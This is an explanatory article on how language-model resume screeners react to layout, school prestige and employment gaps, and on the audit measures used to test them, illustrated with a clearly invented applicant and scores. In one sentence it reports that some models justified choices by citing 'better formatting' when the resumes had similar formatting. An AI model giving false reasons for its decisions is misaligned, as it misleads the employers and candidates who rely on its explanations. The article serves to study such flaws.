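# How Formatting, School Prestige and Employment Gaps Sway Language Models That Judge Resumes

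## Resume screening by language models and what counts as a surface feature

Resume screening is the stage of hiring when an employer decides, from written applications alone, whom to consider further. Recruiters used to do this by reading resumes and searching them for keywords. Many now give part of the work to a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM screener is an LLM used to score, rank, compare or shortlist resumes for a job.

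Surface features of a resume are properties that can change while the evidence of what the candidate can do stays the same or nearly the same. Page layout is a clear example. School names and employment gaps are less clear examples, since either might carry a little evidence about the candidate. Researchers test a language model that screens resumes by changing one such feature and checking whether its judgement changes. The experiment does not show whether the judgement should have changed.

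### What a screener receives and returns

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues built a simple screener and described it in full in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, which makes it a useful example even though its models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and others of that generation) are now old. They obtained applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district and kept the 801 that had both a resume and a video interview. They converted the resumes from various file formats to PDF, removed personal details by hand, and used optical character recognition to turn the page images into plain text. For each applicant, they gave the model the job's requirements, the resume text and a transcript of the interview, and asked it to summarise the candidate's qualifications and give ratings from 1 to 5. The last rating was an overall recommendation, from "definitely do not hire" to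 "definitely hire". As far as the researchers knew, the district itself used no such system.

When a model receives a resume as plain text, the layout affects it only through the extraction software's output. The model doesn't get the fonts, white space or coloured sidebar, and the software may interleave the lines of two columns, leaving a job title several lines above its dates.

The prompt can be short. The one in *Bias in the Tails* (2026) assigns the model the role of hiring manager, provides a job description and a summary of the applicant, and requires only three whole numbers from 1 to 10 in return, for competence, agency (roughly, initiative) and fit. Because the model sees a summary of the applicant, anything the summary omits cannot affect the score.

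Ratings are only one form of answer. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, test six:

| Form of answer | What the model returns |
|---|---|
| Binary | Shortlist or reject |
| Ordinal | A suitability category from 1 to 5 |
| Scalar | A suitability score from 0 to 100 |
| Rubric | For each qualification checked, whether the evidence is present, absent or unclear |
| Pairwise | The stronger of two candidates, or a tie |
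| Listwise | A ranking of four candidates |

An answer in any of these forms affects a candidate only when a rule is applied to it. In the design that Roy and colleagues describe, the employer sets the job requirements, the rules for advancing or rejecting candidates based on an assessment, and the permissions for granting exceptions. A candidate who scores 71 advances if the cutoff is 70 but not if it is 75. A surface feature worth three points therefore changes the outcome only for candidates near the cutoff.

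### Embedding retrieval and generative judges

Some AI matching software never asks a model for a judgement. It uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers (a vector) in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching*, most of them at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, describe the usual arrangement. The system encodes every resume once, in advance. When a job order arrives, the system encodes that too and ranks the candidates by cosine similarity. Since each vector has length one, the similarity is simply the inner product of the job's vector and the resume's:

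$$s(q,d) = \mathbf{e}_q^{\top}\mathbf{e}_d \in [-1, 1]$$

The model processes the job and the resume separately, which lets the method search millions of profiles but also makes it coarse. It handles paraphrase and translation well, but it can give too little weight to a short licence code on which the whole application depends. The ManpowerGroup pipeline therefore merges the vector ranking with a keyword ranking.

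A generative judge takes the job description and the resume in one input and writes an answer. LLM screeners, as defined above, are generative judges. Many systems combine embeddings with a judge. *Synapse* (2026), for example, uses embeddings for a broad first pass and a more expressive model to rerank the results. The first pass can eliminate a candidate before the resume reaches a judge.

The two methods respond to surface features differently. Cosine similarity depends on the whole text, so a line about a famous university can shift the vector even if the employer doesn't care about universities, and the output is a number with no explanation. An employer can tell a generative judge to ignore the university and can ask for its reasons, but the employer needs to test whether the model complies, and the reasons may be false. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman,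 Shen and colleagues (2026) found that some models justified a choice by citing "better formatting" when the two resumes had similar formatting.

Studies do not always distinguish between these kinds of system. The survey of earlier work in *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) groups studies that used GPT-4 or Gemini only to produce vectors with studies in which a model assigned scores, under the single heading of LLM-based screening. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) argue more broadly that retrieving candidates, estimating whether they meet the requirements and recommending an interview are distinct decisions, and that combining them into one "AI match score" makes systems hard to compare and easy to oversell.

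### How widely employers use them

Adoption figures differ widely, partly because they count different things. Castleman and colleagues repeat a claim that roughly 90% of employers "allegedly" use AI tools to filter and rank candidates. *The State of AI in HR 2026*, from SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, gives much lower figures. In a December 2025 survey of SHRM's research panel, 39% of respondents said their organisations had AI in the human-resources function, and 27% said they had it in recruiting. The report gives its sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another, which hardly matters at this precision. Of organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% had adopted AI somewhere in human resources, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100.

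Even the 27% probably overstates the use of LLM screeners, because it includes tasks like scheduling interviews and placing job advertisements. But the share of applicants who encounter a screener may well exceed the share of employers who run one, because large employers receive so many applications. Anecdotal evidence that Castleman and colleagues cite also suggests that some recruiters use general-purpose models without their employer's approval, which would raise actual use.

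Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The employers had volunteered, so the sample can't show how common any practice is. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) mainly concludes that many employers who automate recruitment are probably letting systems make decisions without meaningful human involvement. According to the report's *Key findings*, employers tend to use the tools early in recruitment, for tasks that include scoring and ranking candidates from their CVs, and mainly for jobs that draw many applicants and for graduate or early-career roles. Early-career resumes tend to contain little, so the name of a school makes up more of what a screener has to go on.

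### The correspondence experiment

Comparing real applicants who have a feature with those who lack it doesn't show whether the feature itself affected the decision, because the groups may differ in other ways. Graduates of famous schools, for example, may also have had better internships. Researchers avoid this problem with correspondence experiments, in which they send out applications they have written or altered themselves and vary one cue. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious resumes, each randomly assigned a White-sounding or an African-American-sounding name. Resumes with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks for interviews. Because the names were assigned at random, systematic differences in the rest of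 the resume could not explain the gap.

The design is cheaper and better controlled with a model. An employer who received the same resume under two names might well notice. A model that handles each request separately has no record of the earlier version, so a researcher can give it both versions (a counterfactual pair) as often as the budget allows. Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each real application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing names, titles and pronouns. They also asked the models to state each synthetic applicant's race and gender, to check that the models had picked up the cues. In most cases the answers matched what the researchers intended more than 90% of the time.

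A historically Black college or a women's college on a resume would have signalled race or gender, which the researchers were trying to control, so they replaced the real colleges with random picks from three Texas universities of similar rank. An experiment on school prestige has the reverse problem, because swapping one school for another may also change the applicant's apparent race, gender, region or family income.

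Anti-discrimination norms are meant to ensure similar treatment for similarly qualified people, but qualifications are, as Gaebler and colleagues put it, "inherently hard to measure". The experiment therefore holds everything else equal and tests only whether the cue made a difference, not whether it is relevant to qualifications. That is enough for names, since hardly anyone would argue that a name bears on the ability to teach, but people do argue that schools and employment gaps bear on ability.

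### Relevant and irrelevant attributes

Castleman and colleagues give that argument a formal shape. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all attributes a candidate could have, such as skills, degrees, years of experience, a name or a hobby, and let $f(c)$ be the attributes of candidate $c$. For a given job $j$, divide $\mathcal{X}$ into the relevant attributes $X_j^+$, which are meaningful for performance in the job, and the irrelevant attributes $X_j^-$, which should not influence the decision. Every attribute falls on exactly one side. They then lay down two axioms for any valid screening process. The first is strict preference:

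$$\big(f(c)\cap X_j^+\big) \supset \big(f(c')\cap X_j^+\big) \;\Rightarrow\; c \succ_j c'$$

In words, a candidate who has every relevant attribute that a rival has, and at least one more, should come out ahead. The other axiom is indifference:

$$\big(f(c)\cap X_j^+\big) = \big(f(c')\cap X_j^+\big) \;\Rightarrow\; c \sim_j c'$$

Candidates with identical relevant attributes should count as equals, whatever their names or hobbies. (Criterion validity and discriminant validity, two measures that audits use, record how often a screener obeys strict preference and indifference respectively.)

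The axioms do not assign weights to attributes or rank two candidates who each have something the other lacks, such as a second language for one and two more years in the trade for the other. Castleman and colleagues present them as necessary conditions, so a screener that violates them is making an error, but one that satisfies them may still choose badly in harder cases.

The hard part is drawing the line between $X_j^+$ and $X_j^-$. For their own tests, the researchers fill $X_j^+$ with the required and preferred qualifications in the job posting. That is sensible for an audit, but it lets whoever wrote the posting decide what is relevant, and employers change their minds. In the survey for SHRM's *2026 Talent Trends* (2026), 26% of human-resources professionals reported that their organisations had dropped degree requirements for certain positions. Of those, 74% had since hired at least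 one person they would previously have considered unqualified. What a degree indicates about a person had presumably not changed when these employers stopped requiring one.

The division also has no room for attributes that are slightly relevant. For a doubtful cue it helps to ask whether the cue changes the probability that the candidate can do the job, given everything else on the page:

$$P(\text{competent} \mid \text{cue, rest of resume}) \;\text{ against }\; P(\text{competent} \mid \text{rest of resume})$$

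In most jobs, a resume's layout predicts almost nothing about how well the candidate would do the work. Graphic design is an exception, because a designer's resume is a sample of that work. A school's name may be a weak signal, since selective schools admit people partly on ability, though they also admit people whose families could pay for preparation. The name should add very little after ten years of documented work, but it might add more for a new graduate. An employment gap could mean that skills have gone stale, which would matter more in a trade whose tools or licences change quickly. It could equally be due to childcare, an illness or a layoff, with little or no loss of skill, and resumes often give no reason. Even when a cue is predictive, an employer may choose to ignore it or may be legally required to do so.

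### One resume in three altered versions

Suppose a company wants a payroll specialist. The posting asks for a degree in accounting, three years of payroll work, and experience of filing payroll taxes in more than one state. An invented applicant, Dana Whitlock, sends this:

> Payroll specialist, Harlow Freight, March 2021 to present. Runs payroll for 420 staff and files payroll taxes in three states.
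>
> Payroll assistant, Benning Dairy, June 2018 to February 2021. Checked timesheets and corrected pay errors.
>
> Degree in accounting, Carrow State University, 2018.

A researcher makes three altered versions and puts all four to a screener, which returns these (equally invented) scores out of 100:

| Version | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 78 |
| Layout | Same words, in two columns | 74 |
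| School | Carrow State becomes a famous private university | 83 |
| Gap | The Benning job ends in February 2020, leaving a year without work | 70 |

The screener is sensitive to formatting, school prestige and employment gaps, provided that its score for the original resume does not vary by several points when it scores that resume again. Measurement can establish this sensitivity, but calling any of the score differences a mistake requires an argument about whether the cue is relevant, and that argument differs for each cue.

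Layout should not affect the score here, because payroll work involves no page design and the words are identical. The four-point loss is therefore an error, though not necessarily the model's. If the text extraction put the Harlow dates next to the Benning job, the model's score may have been reasonable for the garbled history it received, and the extraction software is at fault.

The posting specifies a degree in accounting, and both versions of the resume have one. By that standard, the university's name is irrelevant and the five extra points are an error. An employer might reply that graduates of the famous university do better in its payroll office. The employer would need to show that this holds among people with eight years of experience, and that the advantage is worth five points rather than one.

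The gap is the messiest alteration because it also shortens Whitlock's time at Benning Dairy from 33 months to 21. If the relevant attributes are the ones in the posting, the Harlow job alone covers the three years and indifference applies. If every additional year of payroll work is relevant, the original has everything the altered version has plus another year, so strict preference requires the screener to favour it. The researcher could restore the lost year by moving the degree and the start of the Benning job back to 2017, but then Whitlock would appear a year older. The gap also ended in 2021, and Whitlock has done steady payroll work since, so there have been years to regain any lost practice. Eight points looks like far too large a difference for lost practice to justify. That judgment depends on what payroll work demands, which scoring the resume more times would not reveal.

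## How audits measure sensitivity to surface features

Dana Whitlock's altered resumes gave one score difference per cue. A researcher who repeats the test on hundreds of resumes has to summarize the results with a few measures, and the same scores can show almost no effect on one measure and a large effect on another.

### Score differences and flipped decisions

In this hypothetical example, a screener scores six applicants twice, once with their resumes in one column and once in two columns, and the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 75.

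| Applicant | One column | Two columns | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 85 | −3 | Interview both times |
| B | 81 | 83 | +2 | Interview both times |
| C | 77 | 73 | −4 | Loses the interview |
| D | 74 | 76 | +2 | Gains an interview |
| E | 69 | 66 | −3 | Rejection both times |
| F | 62 | 61 | −1 | Rejection both times |

The mean score difference is the average change. If $r_i$ is the original resume, $r_i'$ the altered one and $s$ the score, then

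$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(s(r_i') - s(r_i)\big)$$

The average change here is −7/6, or about −1.2 points. Gains and losses partly cancel, so it helps to also report the average absolute change, which is 2.5 points.

The flip rate counts changed decisions. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, define it for a decision function $f$ as

$$\text{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f(r_i) \neq f(r_i')\big]$$

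where the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Two of the six decisions flip, a rate of 33%. The employer still holds three interviews, so anyone who watched only the total would notice nothing.

How many decisions a given score difference flips depends on where the applicants stand. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 60 to 90, the cutoff is 75, and a cue costs every applicant one point. Only those who would have scored at least 75 but less than 76 lose their interviews. That band covers one point of a thirty-point range:

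$$\frac{1}{90-60} \approx 3.3\%$$

That figure is a share of all applicants. Among those who would otherwise have got an interview, the share is twice as large, 6.7%. Both shares would be larger if more applicants scored near the cutoff. If half the applicants scored between 75 and 80, again spread evenly, the same one-point drop would keep 10% of all applicants from getting an interview.

Coarse scores complicate the sum. If the screener uses only the multiples of five from 60 to 90, each equally often, then one applicant in seven sits exactly on the cutoff:

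| How scores are distributed | What the cue costs | Applicants who drop below 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly, with any value possible | 1 point | 3.3% |
| On multiples of five | 1 point, so that 75 becomes 74 | 14.3% |
| On multiples of five, after rounding an evenly spread judgement | 1 point before rounding | 3.3% |

In the last case, the cue has no visible effect on 80% of applicants and lowers the scores of the other 20% by five points, so the average loss is still one point. Moving the cutoff from 75 to 73 would eliminate the 14.3%, because a score of 74 would pass.

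Ties matter just as much when the employer has a fixed number of interviews to offer. Suppose 70 applicants, ten on each of the seven scores, compete for 35 interviews. The thirty who score 80 or more all get one, which leaves five for the ten who score 75. A random draw gives each of those ten a 50% chance. If a cue lowers one of their scores by a single point, that applicant falls behind the other nine and has no chance.

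### Does the screener prefer the better candidate?

A flip isn't necessarily an error. As Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, point out, a change of layout can turn a wrong decision into a right one. Nor is stability a virtue by itself, because a screener that gives everyone 75 never flips. In their tests a simple keyword-ranking formula called BM25 changed only 4% of its decisions when the presentation changed, but it scored the stronger candidate higher in just 48.8% of pairs. (They warn that the low flip rate is partly an artefact, because the rewrites kept many of the keywords.)

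Audits therefore also need pairs of candidates for whom the right answer is known. Castleman and colleagues let the model choose either candidate or abstain, which they write as $\bot$. Criterion validity is the share of unequal pairs $S$ in which the model's choice $P$ is the better-qualified candidate $c^+$:

$$\text{Criterion validity} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(c^+,c^-)\in S}\mathbb{1}\big[P(c^+,c^-)=c^+\big]$$

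Discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs $E$ in which the model abstains:

$$\text{Discriminant validity} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(c_A,c_B)\in E}\mathbb{1}\big[P(c_A,c_B)=\bot\big]$$

Suppose a screener sees 20 unequal pairs. It picks the stronger candidate in 15, picks the weaker in three and abstains in two, so its criterion validity is 0.75. It then sees 20 equal pairs, abstains in six and chooses a candidate in 14, so its discriminant validity is 0.30. If one member of each equal pair has an employment gap, discriminant validity is 0.30 whether the screener chose the candidate with the gap in seven of those 14 pairs or in none. Castleman and colleagues therefore also record how often each group wins. When they forbid abstention, an unbiased screener should choose each group in about half of the equal pairs. A screener that chose at random would do the same, so the selection rate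 is useful only alongside criterion validity.

Chen and Xiao calculate validity from scores the model gives each resume separately. The stronger candidate must score higher, and a tie counts as a failure, so validity can fall below one half even if the model doesn't prefer weaker candidates. They measure how the model treats equal candidates by the share of equal pairs that get identical scores. That measure depends heavily on the scale, since two equal candidates will tie far more often on a scale of 1 to 5 than on a scale of 0 to 100.

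### Rankings and shortlists

Some screeners return an ordering, and for these the usual summary is Kendall's tau. It compares two rankings of the same $n$ candidates by looking at every pair. If $C$ pairs keep their order and $D$ pairs reverse it, then, without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for a complete reversal. In the six-applicant example, only C and D change places, so 14 of the 15 pairs keep their order and tau is (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87. Tau gives a swap at the bottom of the list the same weight as one across the shortlist cutoff, though only the second changes who gets an interview.

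A direct measure of that is exclusion from the top $n$, which Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, introduced for embedding models. Let $D_n$ be the set of resumes that make the top $n$ for a job. The measure is the share of them that fall out after an alteration:

$$\text{exclusion}_n = \frac{\big|\{d \in D_n : \text{rank}(d') > n\}\big|}{|D_n|}$$

If the list in the invented example has three places, C drops out and exclusion is one third. Seshadri and colleagues changed the gender or race suggested by applicants' names and found that, on average, 45.75% of the top five dropped out. The figure for the top 100 was lower but still above 12% for every model. The measure is strict for short lists, because a resume in fifth place drops out of the top five if it falls just one rank.

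Rank measures can miss a penalty that applies equally to every altered resume if those resumes are ranked only against each other. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) rank them this way in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. If a cue lowered every score by five points, the order would stay the same, and the audit would record no change in rank or in the shortlist. Real applicants with the cue would lose places because they compete against applicants without it. The researchers also report score differences, which would reveal this penalty. Chen and Xiao's flip rate has the same limitation because it compares two candidates in the original format with the same two in an altered format, so it captures only the part of the effect that differs between the two candidates.

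Yashwant and colleagues work through an example with 100 base candidates and five jobs. Score changes and shortlist retention stayed within tolerance for every alteration, but two ranking measures gave borderline results, one of them for the neutral baseline, where the researchers had added no cue.

### Regression weights

An audit that varies several cues at once needs a way to separate them. Suppose Whitlock's researcher adds one more version, with both the famous university and the gap, and it scores 79. There are now four scores: 78 with neither cue, 83 with the university, 70 with the gap and 79 with both. A regression describes them with an equation

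$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{school} + \beta_2\,\text{gap} + \beta_3\,(\text{school}\times\text{gap}) + \varepsilon$$

in which "school" and "gap" are 1 when the cue is present and 0 when it is absent, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The weights that fit are $\beta_0 = 78$, $\beta_1 = 5$, $\beta_2 = -8$ and $\beta_3 = 4$. The last of them, the interaction, means that the gap costs a Carrow State graduate eight points and a graduate of the famous university four. Without that term the regression would give averages, +7 for the school and −6 for the gap, and the difference would disappear from view.

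Weights put cues and qualifications on the same scale. If each year of payroll experience adds two points, a gap with a weight of −6 lowers the score as much as losing three years of that experience. The comparison depends on what the researcher chose to vary. A three-year gap would probably lower the score more than a one-year gap, so neither weight applies to employment gaps in general.

For yes-or-no decisions, researchers generally use logistic regression, which gives each cue a weight that raises or lowers the odds of an interview. A weight of −0.7 roughly halves the odds. An applicant's chance of an interview would fall from 50% to 33%, or from 95% to about 90%. A cue with the same negative weight for everyone therefore lowers the chances of borderline applicants the most.

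### The noise floor

All of these measures assume that the screener would have given the same answer if nothing had changed, but often it would not. HackerRank, a company that sells coding tests to employers, published the code of a resume-scoring agent, and the code became popular in 2026. Kinsky (2026), in *HackerRank open sourced its ATS* (applicant tracking system, the software that stores and sorts applications), describes running the agent on a single resume and getting a score of 90. Kinsky then deleted some debugging statements, ran the same command again and got 74.

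Kinsky then ran it 100 times. The scores ranged from 66 to 99, and with a cutoff of 85 the resume would have failed 65% of the time. If each run passes independently with probability $p$, two runs disagree with probability

$$2p(1-p) = 2 \times 0.35 \times 0.65 \approx 46\%$$

So if a researcher scored this resume once with a cue that had no effect and once without it, the decision would still flip nearly half the time. That rate is the noise floor for this resume at this cutoff. At a cutoff of 60, which the resume always passed, the noise floor would be zero.

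The agent makes six calls to a language model to extract facts from the resume and adds material from the applicant's GitHub page, where programmers publish code. The model then grades everything. Technical skills received 8 out of 10 in 98 of the 100 runs. Most of the variation came from the scores for personal projects and open-source work, which account for 65 of the 100 basic points and require more judgement. Kinsky attributes the variation to this judgement, which is plausible, but the test does not show how much came from the grading and how much from the extraction.

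The default model, Gemma 3 4B, is small enough to run on a personal computer. A more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did somewhat better, with scores from 48 to 64 over fifty runs. It consistently gave work experience 25 out of 25, but it did the same for an old resume of Kinsky's that listed a single internship, so that category no longer distinguished the two resumes.

Kinsky's runs used a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, but even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical scores. Kinsky quotes another user who reported scores of 27, 34, 32, 34, 34 and 30 from six consecutive runs at zero.

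Commercial products can also give the same resume different scores, which adds to the thin evidence from one resume and one free tool. For *Humanless Resources?*, the London-based charity Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms in early 2026. Its staff created ten identical listings for a legal officer and sent the same CV to each. On Talenteria, the scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) gives a cutoff of 6, within that range, for a later phase of the test. Talenteria's scores also varied when staff sent the CV ten times to one listing. Manatal was more consistent and gave eight of ten identical technologist applications a score of 28%. Talenteria replied that it had since moved to a newer model and changed its scoring, so the figures may not describe its current product.

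Basu and Chakraborty estimate a noise floor differently. Their ICE-Guard tests use short decision scenarios from ten fields, including hiring. To estimate the floor, they wrote 300 control pairs, 30 per field, whose two versions differed only in punctuation or in one synonym, such as "significant" for "substantial". About 5% of decisions flipped, so they treat a cue as influential only if its flip rate is significantly above 5%.

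Using the same 5% noise floor for every model is questionable. Three of Basu and Chakraborty's eleven models had overall flip rates of only 1.1% to 1.3%, even when names, credentials and phrasing were swapped. Their own noise is presumably well below 5%, so a real effect of 3% or 4% could be mistaken for noise. The floor also makes real effects hard to detect in small samples. With 50 scenarios, a cue must cause at least six flips to exceed the floor at the usual 5% significance level. Basu and Chakraborty put the chance of detecting a true flip rate of 10% with 50 scenarios at 80%, but the binomial distribution gives about 38%.

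They also propose comparing each cue with 20 random word substitutions of the same length in the same part of the text. This is useful because it separates sensitivity to the cue from sensitivity to any edit. But the formula as printed doesn't work, because it counts a "win" for the cue only when the decision flips. The win rate therefore can't exceed the flip rate, and the required 55% is far above any flip rate they report for the ten fields.

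Synonyms and commas are themselves surface features, so the 5% is not pure randomness, and in an audit of wording, some of it would be part of the effect being measured. Seshadri and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity. As a control for their race and gender swaps, they exchanged names within one group, such as one White woman's name for another's. Resumes dropped out of the top ranks about as often as when the names crossed groups. Typos and changed spacing also moved resumes out, though generally less than names did. These controls suggest that much of the apparent racial effect was general fragility, but in a study of formatting, the spacing result would itself be the effect of interest.

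The best baseline for measuring the effects of layout and wording is how much the score changes when a model rates the same unchanged file again. Chen and Xiao report no such repeats, so their flip rates include any random variation in the models' scores. One in five of their pairs also consists of equally qualified candidates, whose order can reverse after a very small change in either score.

Averaging over many pairs reduces the noise. Suppose a screener's repeated scores for one resume have a standard deviation of five points. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about seven, and measuring an average effect to within one point takes roughly 200 pairs. In the AI Verify Foundation case study *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025), testers of a hiring tool found it hard to set the number of repeats in advance because the model's outputs varied and drifted. They ran the scoring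 several times and used the results to work out the minimum.

### Design choices that change the answer

Researchers can have the model score each resume separately or show it both at once. Chen and Xiao have the resumes scored separately and then compare the numbers, so one resume cannot affect the other's score. But this method counts a one-point lead as a preference, however noisy the scores are. Castleman and colleagues show both resumes together, which allows a tie but also makes the differing cue easy to spot. They randomise the order because position can sway the choice.

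Castleman and colleagues generate their resumes from 186 real job postings. A model writes a base resume that meets exactly the required qualifications, then produces a weaker version by removing $k$ of them and a stronger version by adding $k$ preferred ones. The better candidate is therefore known, and because the resumes are new, they can't have been in the screener's training data. But models do worse when the candidates are closer, so criterion validity depends on $k$, and two audits with different gaps between candidates are not comparable.

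Synthetic resumes can also exaggerate an effect. Changing the gender of a name pushed 31.8% of Seshadri and colleagues' synthetic resumes out of the top ranks, compared with 25.5% of resumes from a public dataset. They suggest the synthetic resumes overlapped more in content, which would leave the candidates close together and easy to reorder. Basu and Chakraborty found the opposite pattern, with more flips in scenarios built from real criminal records than in invented ones, but they compared one model's results on the real cases with the average of eleven models on the invented ones.

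Any rewrite may accidentally change a fact. Chen and Xiao checked their 510 resume versions with fixed code that rejected any version that omitted a required fact or added a relevant skill, and 505 passed. Such a check could still miss a change from "helped run" to "led". Castleman and colleagues manually reviewed 80 pairs and removed four with minor errors. After these and other corrections, no model's criterion validity changed by more than 0.03.

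Yashwant and colleagues instead propose a drift statistic, the change in the matching score between the base resume and its altered version:

$$\Delta_{\text{qual}} = \big|s(\text{altered}, \text{job}) - s(\text{base}, \text{job})\big|$$

The check needs a judge that is independent of the screener, because $s$ is the score under audit. A large value is supposed to show that the rewrite altered the candidate's qualifications, but it could equally mean that the qualifications are intact and the system is biased, which is what the audit was meant to find out.

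Auditors must also decide what counts as one observation. Chen and Xiao have 1,000 flip comparisons but only 17 occupations, and comparisons within an occupation share candidates and a rubric. They therefore use a cluster bootstrap, in which they draw 17 occupations at random, allowing repeats, recalculate the result, and do this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. For BM25's validity of 0.488, the interval runs from 0.367 to 0.603. Chen and Xiao rightly call intervals this wide pilot-scale evidence.

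Pooling results across jobs can also hide an effect that differs between them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, studied 4 million real applications assessed by one vendor's algorithms. Earlier work that pooled a vendor's data had found little adverse impact by race. When this study analysed each position separately, it found that 25.87% of applications from Black applicants went to positions where the algorithm had an adverse impact on them. A screener that penalises an employment gap heavily in nursing and slightly favours it in sales could show an average effect near zero.

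Finally, an audit with many cues, jobs and models will turn up some effects by luck. ICE-Guard involves 330 tests. If no cue had any effect and each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, about 16 would look significant anyway. Basu and Chakraborty, like Seshadri and colleagues, use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the p-values (the probability of so strong a result if the cue did nothing) from smallest to largest and gives the $i$-th of $m$ tests the limit

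$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure orders the results from smallest p-value to largest and gives each one a limit. It accepts the last result that meets its limit and every result before it. With $q$ at 0.05 and 330 tests, the first limit is 0.00015 and the tenth is 0.0015. This keeps the expected share of false findings near 5%, but it also misses some real effects. Each model answered only ten ordinary scenarios per combination of field and cue, so an isolated effect would have to flip five of the ten answers to count as significant.

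### What New York's bias audits cover

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and their combinations. PageUp, a recruitment-software vendor, publishes its Local Law 144 report, and its *AI Transparency Statement* lists the same categories for its monthly audits. The testers in the AI Verify Foundation case study also based their test on the law's requirements. They made synthetic profiles that varied in sex, race or both, kept the candidates' answers fixed and compared the scores.

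The central measure is the impact ratio, the selection rate of one group divided by that of the most-selected group:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}$$

If a screener advances 40% of women and 50% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.80. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign, but New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

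The law does not require audits to cover age, disability, layout, wording, schools or employment gaps. It also does not require a check that the tool selects better candidates. A screener that picked applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 in a large enough sample. A screener that selected only for prestige would too, if prestige were evenly distributed across the groups. For example, if 100 men and 100 women apply, 20 of each attended a famous university, and the screener advances only those 40 people, the impact ratio is exactly 1.

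A surface feature affects the ratio only when it is more common in one of the protected groups, and even then the audit doesn't identify it. Suppose 20 of the 100 women and 10 of the 100 men have an employment gap, and the screener rejects everyone with a gap and advances everyone else. The selection rates are 80% for women and 90% for men, so the ratio is 0.89. This is above four fifths, even though the screener rejected 30 people solely because of the gap.

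## Same facts, different layout and wording

A resume's length, sentence structure, tone and line order can change while the candidate's record stays the same. Chen and Xiao ran the most direct test of whether LLM screeners ignore such changes. All the models they tested changed many of their decisions, but the models were small and the headline figures probably overstate the problem.

### Four rewrites of 102 invented candidates

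Chen and Xiao picked 17 technical, administrative, customer-facing and health-related jobs from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They turned each job's title, required skills, knowledge and core tasks into a rubric. For each job they invented six candidates: two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified. The candidates differ in how many of the rubric's skills they show, how many years of experience they have and how strong their achievements are.

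Each candidate has an original resume, written in bullet points, and four rewrites of it. The invented examples below show how each rewrite changes a line from Dana Whitlock's resume.

| Version | What changes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | Runs payroll for 420 staff and files payroll taxes in three states. |
| Verbosity | Redundant summary language surrounds the same facts | Payroll specialist whose work is in payroll. Runs payroll for 420 staff and files payroll taxes in three states. |
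| Structure | Bullet points become prose | In this job, Whitlock runs payroll for 420 staff. The work also includes filing payroll taxes in three states. |
| AI polish | The tone becomes smoother, with no new skills | Administers payroll for a workforce of 420 and handles payroll tax filings across three states. |
| Layout | The text shows extraction damage and lines out of order | files payroll taxes in March 2021 to present three states. Runs payroll Harlow Freight for 420 staff and |

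The layout rewrite imitates damage from text extraction and doesn't involve fonts or columns.

Of the 510 versions, 505 passed the automated check for missing facts and added skills. The published totals suggest that all five failures came from one candidate, whose resume failed in all five forms, including the original. Six candidates make 15 pairs per job, or 255 in all, and 250 pairs remained in every form, which is the number left after dropping one candidate. If so, the check never rejected a rewrite whose original had passed, so either the rewrites were very accurate or the check was lenient.

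A simple program that looked for the rubric's phrases and the years of experience ranked every unequal pair correctly, and no rewrite changed any of its decisions. Each version therefore still contained enough information to rank these pairs perfectly. Chen and Xiao note that the program's success follows from how they built the test, and they use it only as a sanity check.

For each of the 1,000 flip comparisons, Chen and Xiao gave both candidates' resumes the same rewrite.

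### Validity and flip rates

The table gives validity (how often the stronger candidate scored higher), the flip rate, and the average Kendall's tau between the original and rewritten rankings. "Raw" and "chat" refer to the prompt format.

| Screener | Validity | Flip rate | Mean tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 0.488 | 4.0% | 0.992 |
| TF-IDF (keywords) | 0.476 | 5.2% | 0.979 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, raw | 0.555 | 37.7% | 0.682 |
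| Llama-3.1-8B, raw | 0.622 | 35.7% | 0.708 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 0.781 | 29.6% | 0.755 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, raw | 0.611 | 31.1% | 0.732 |
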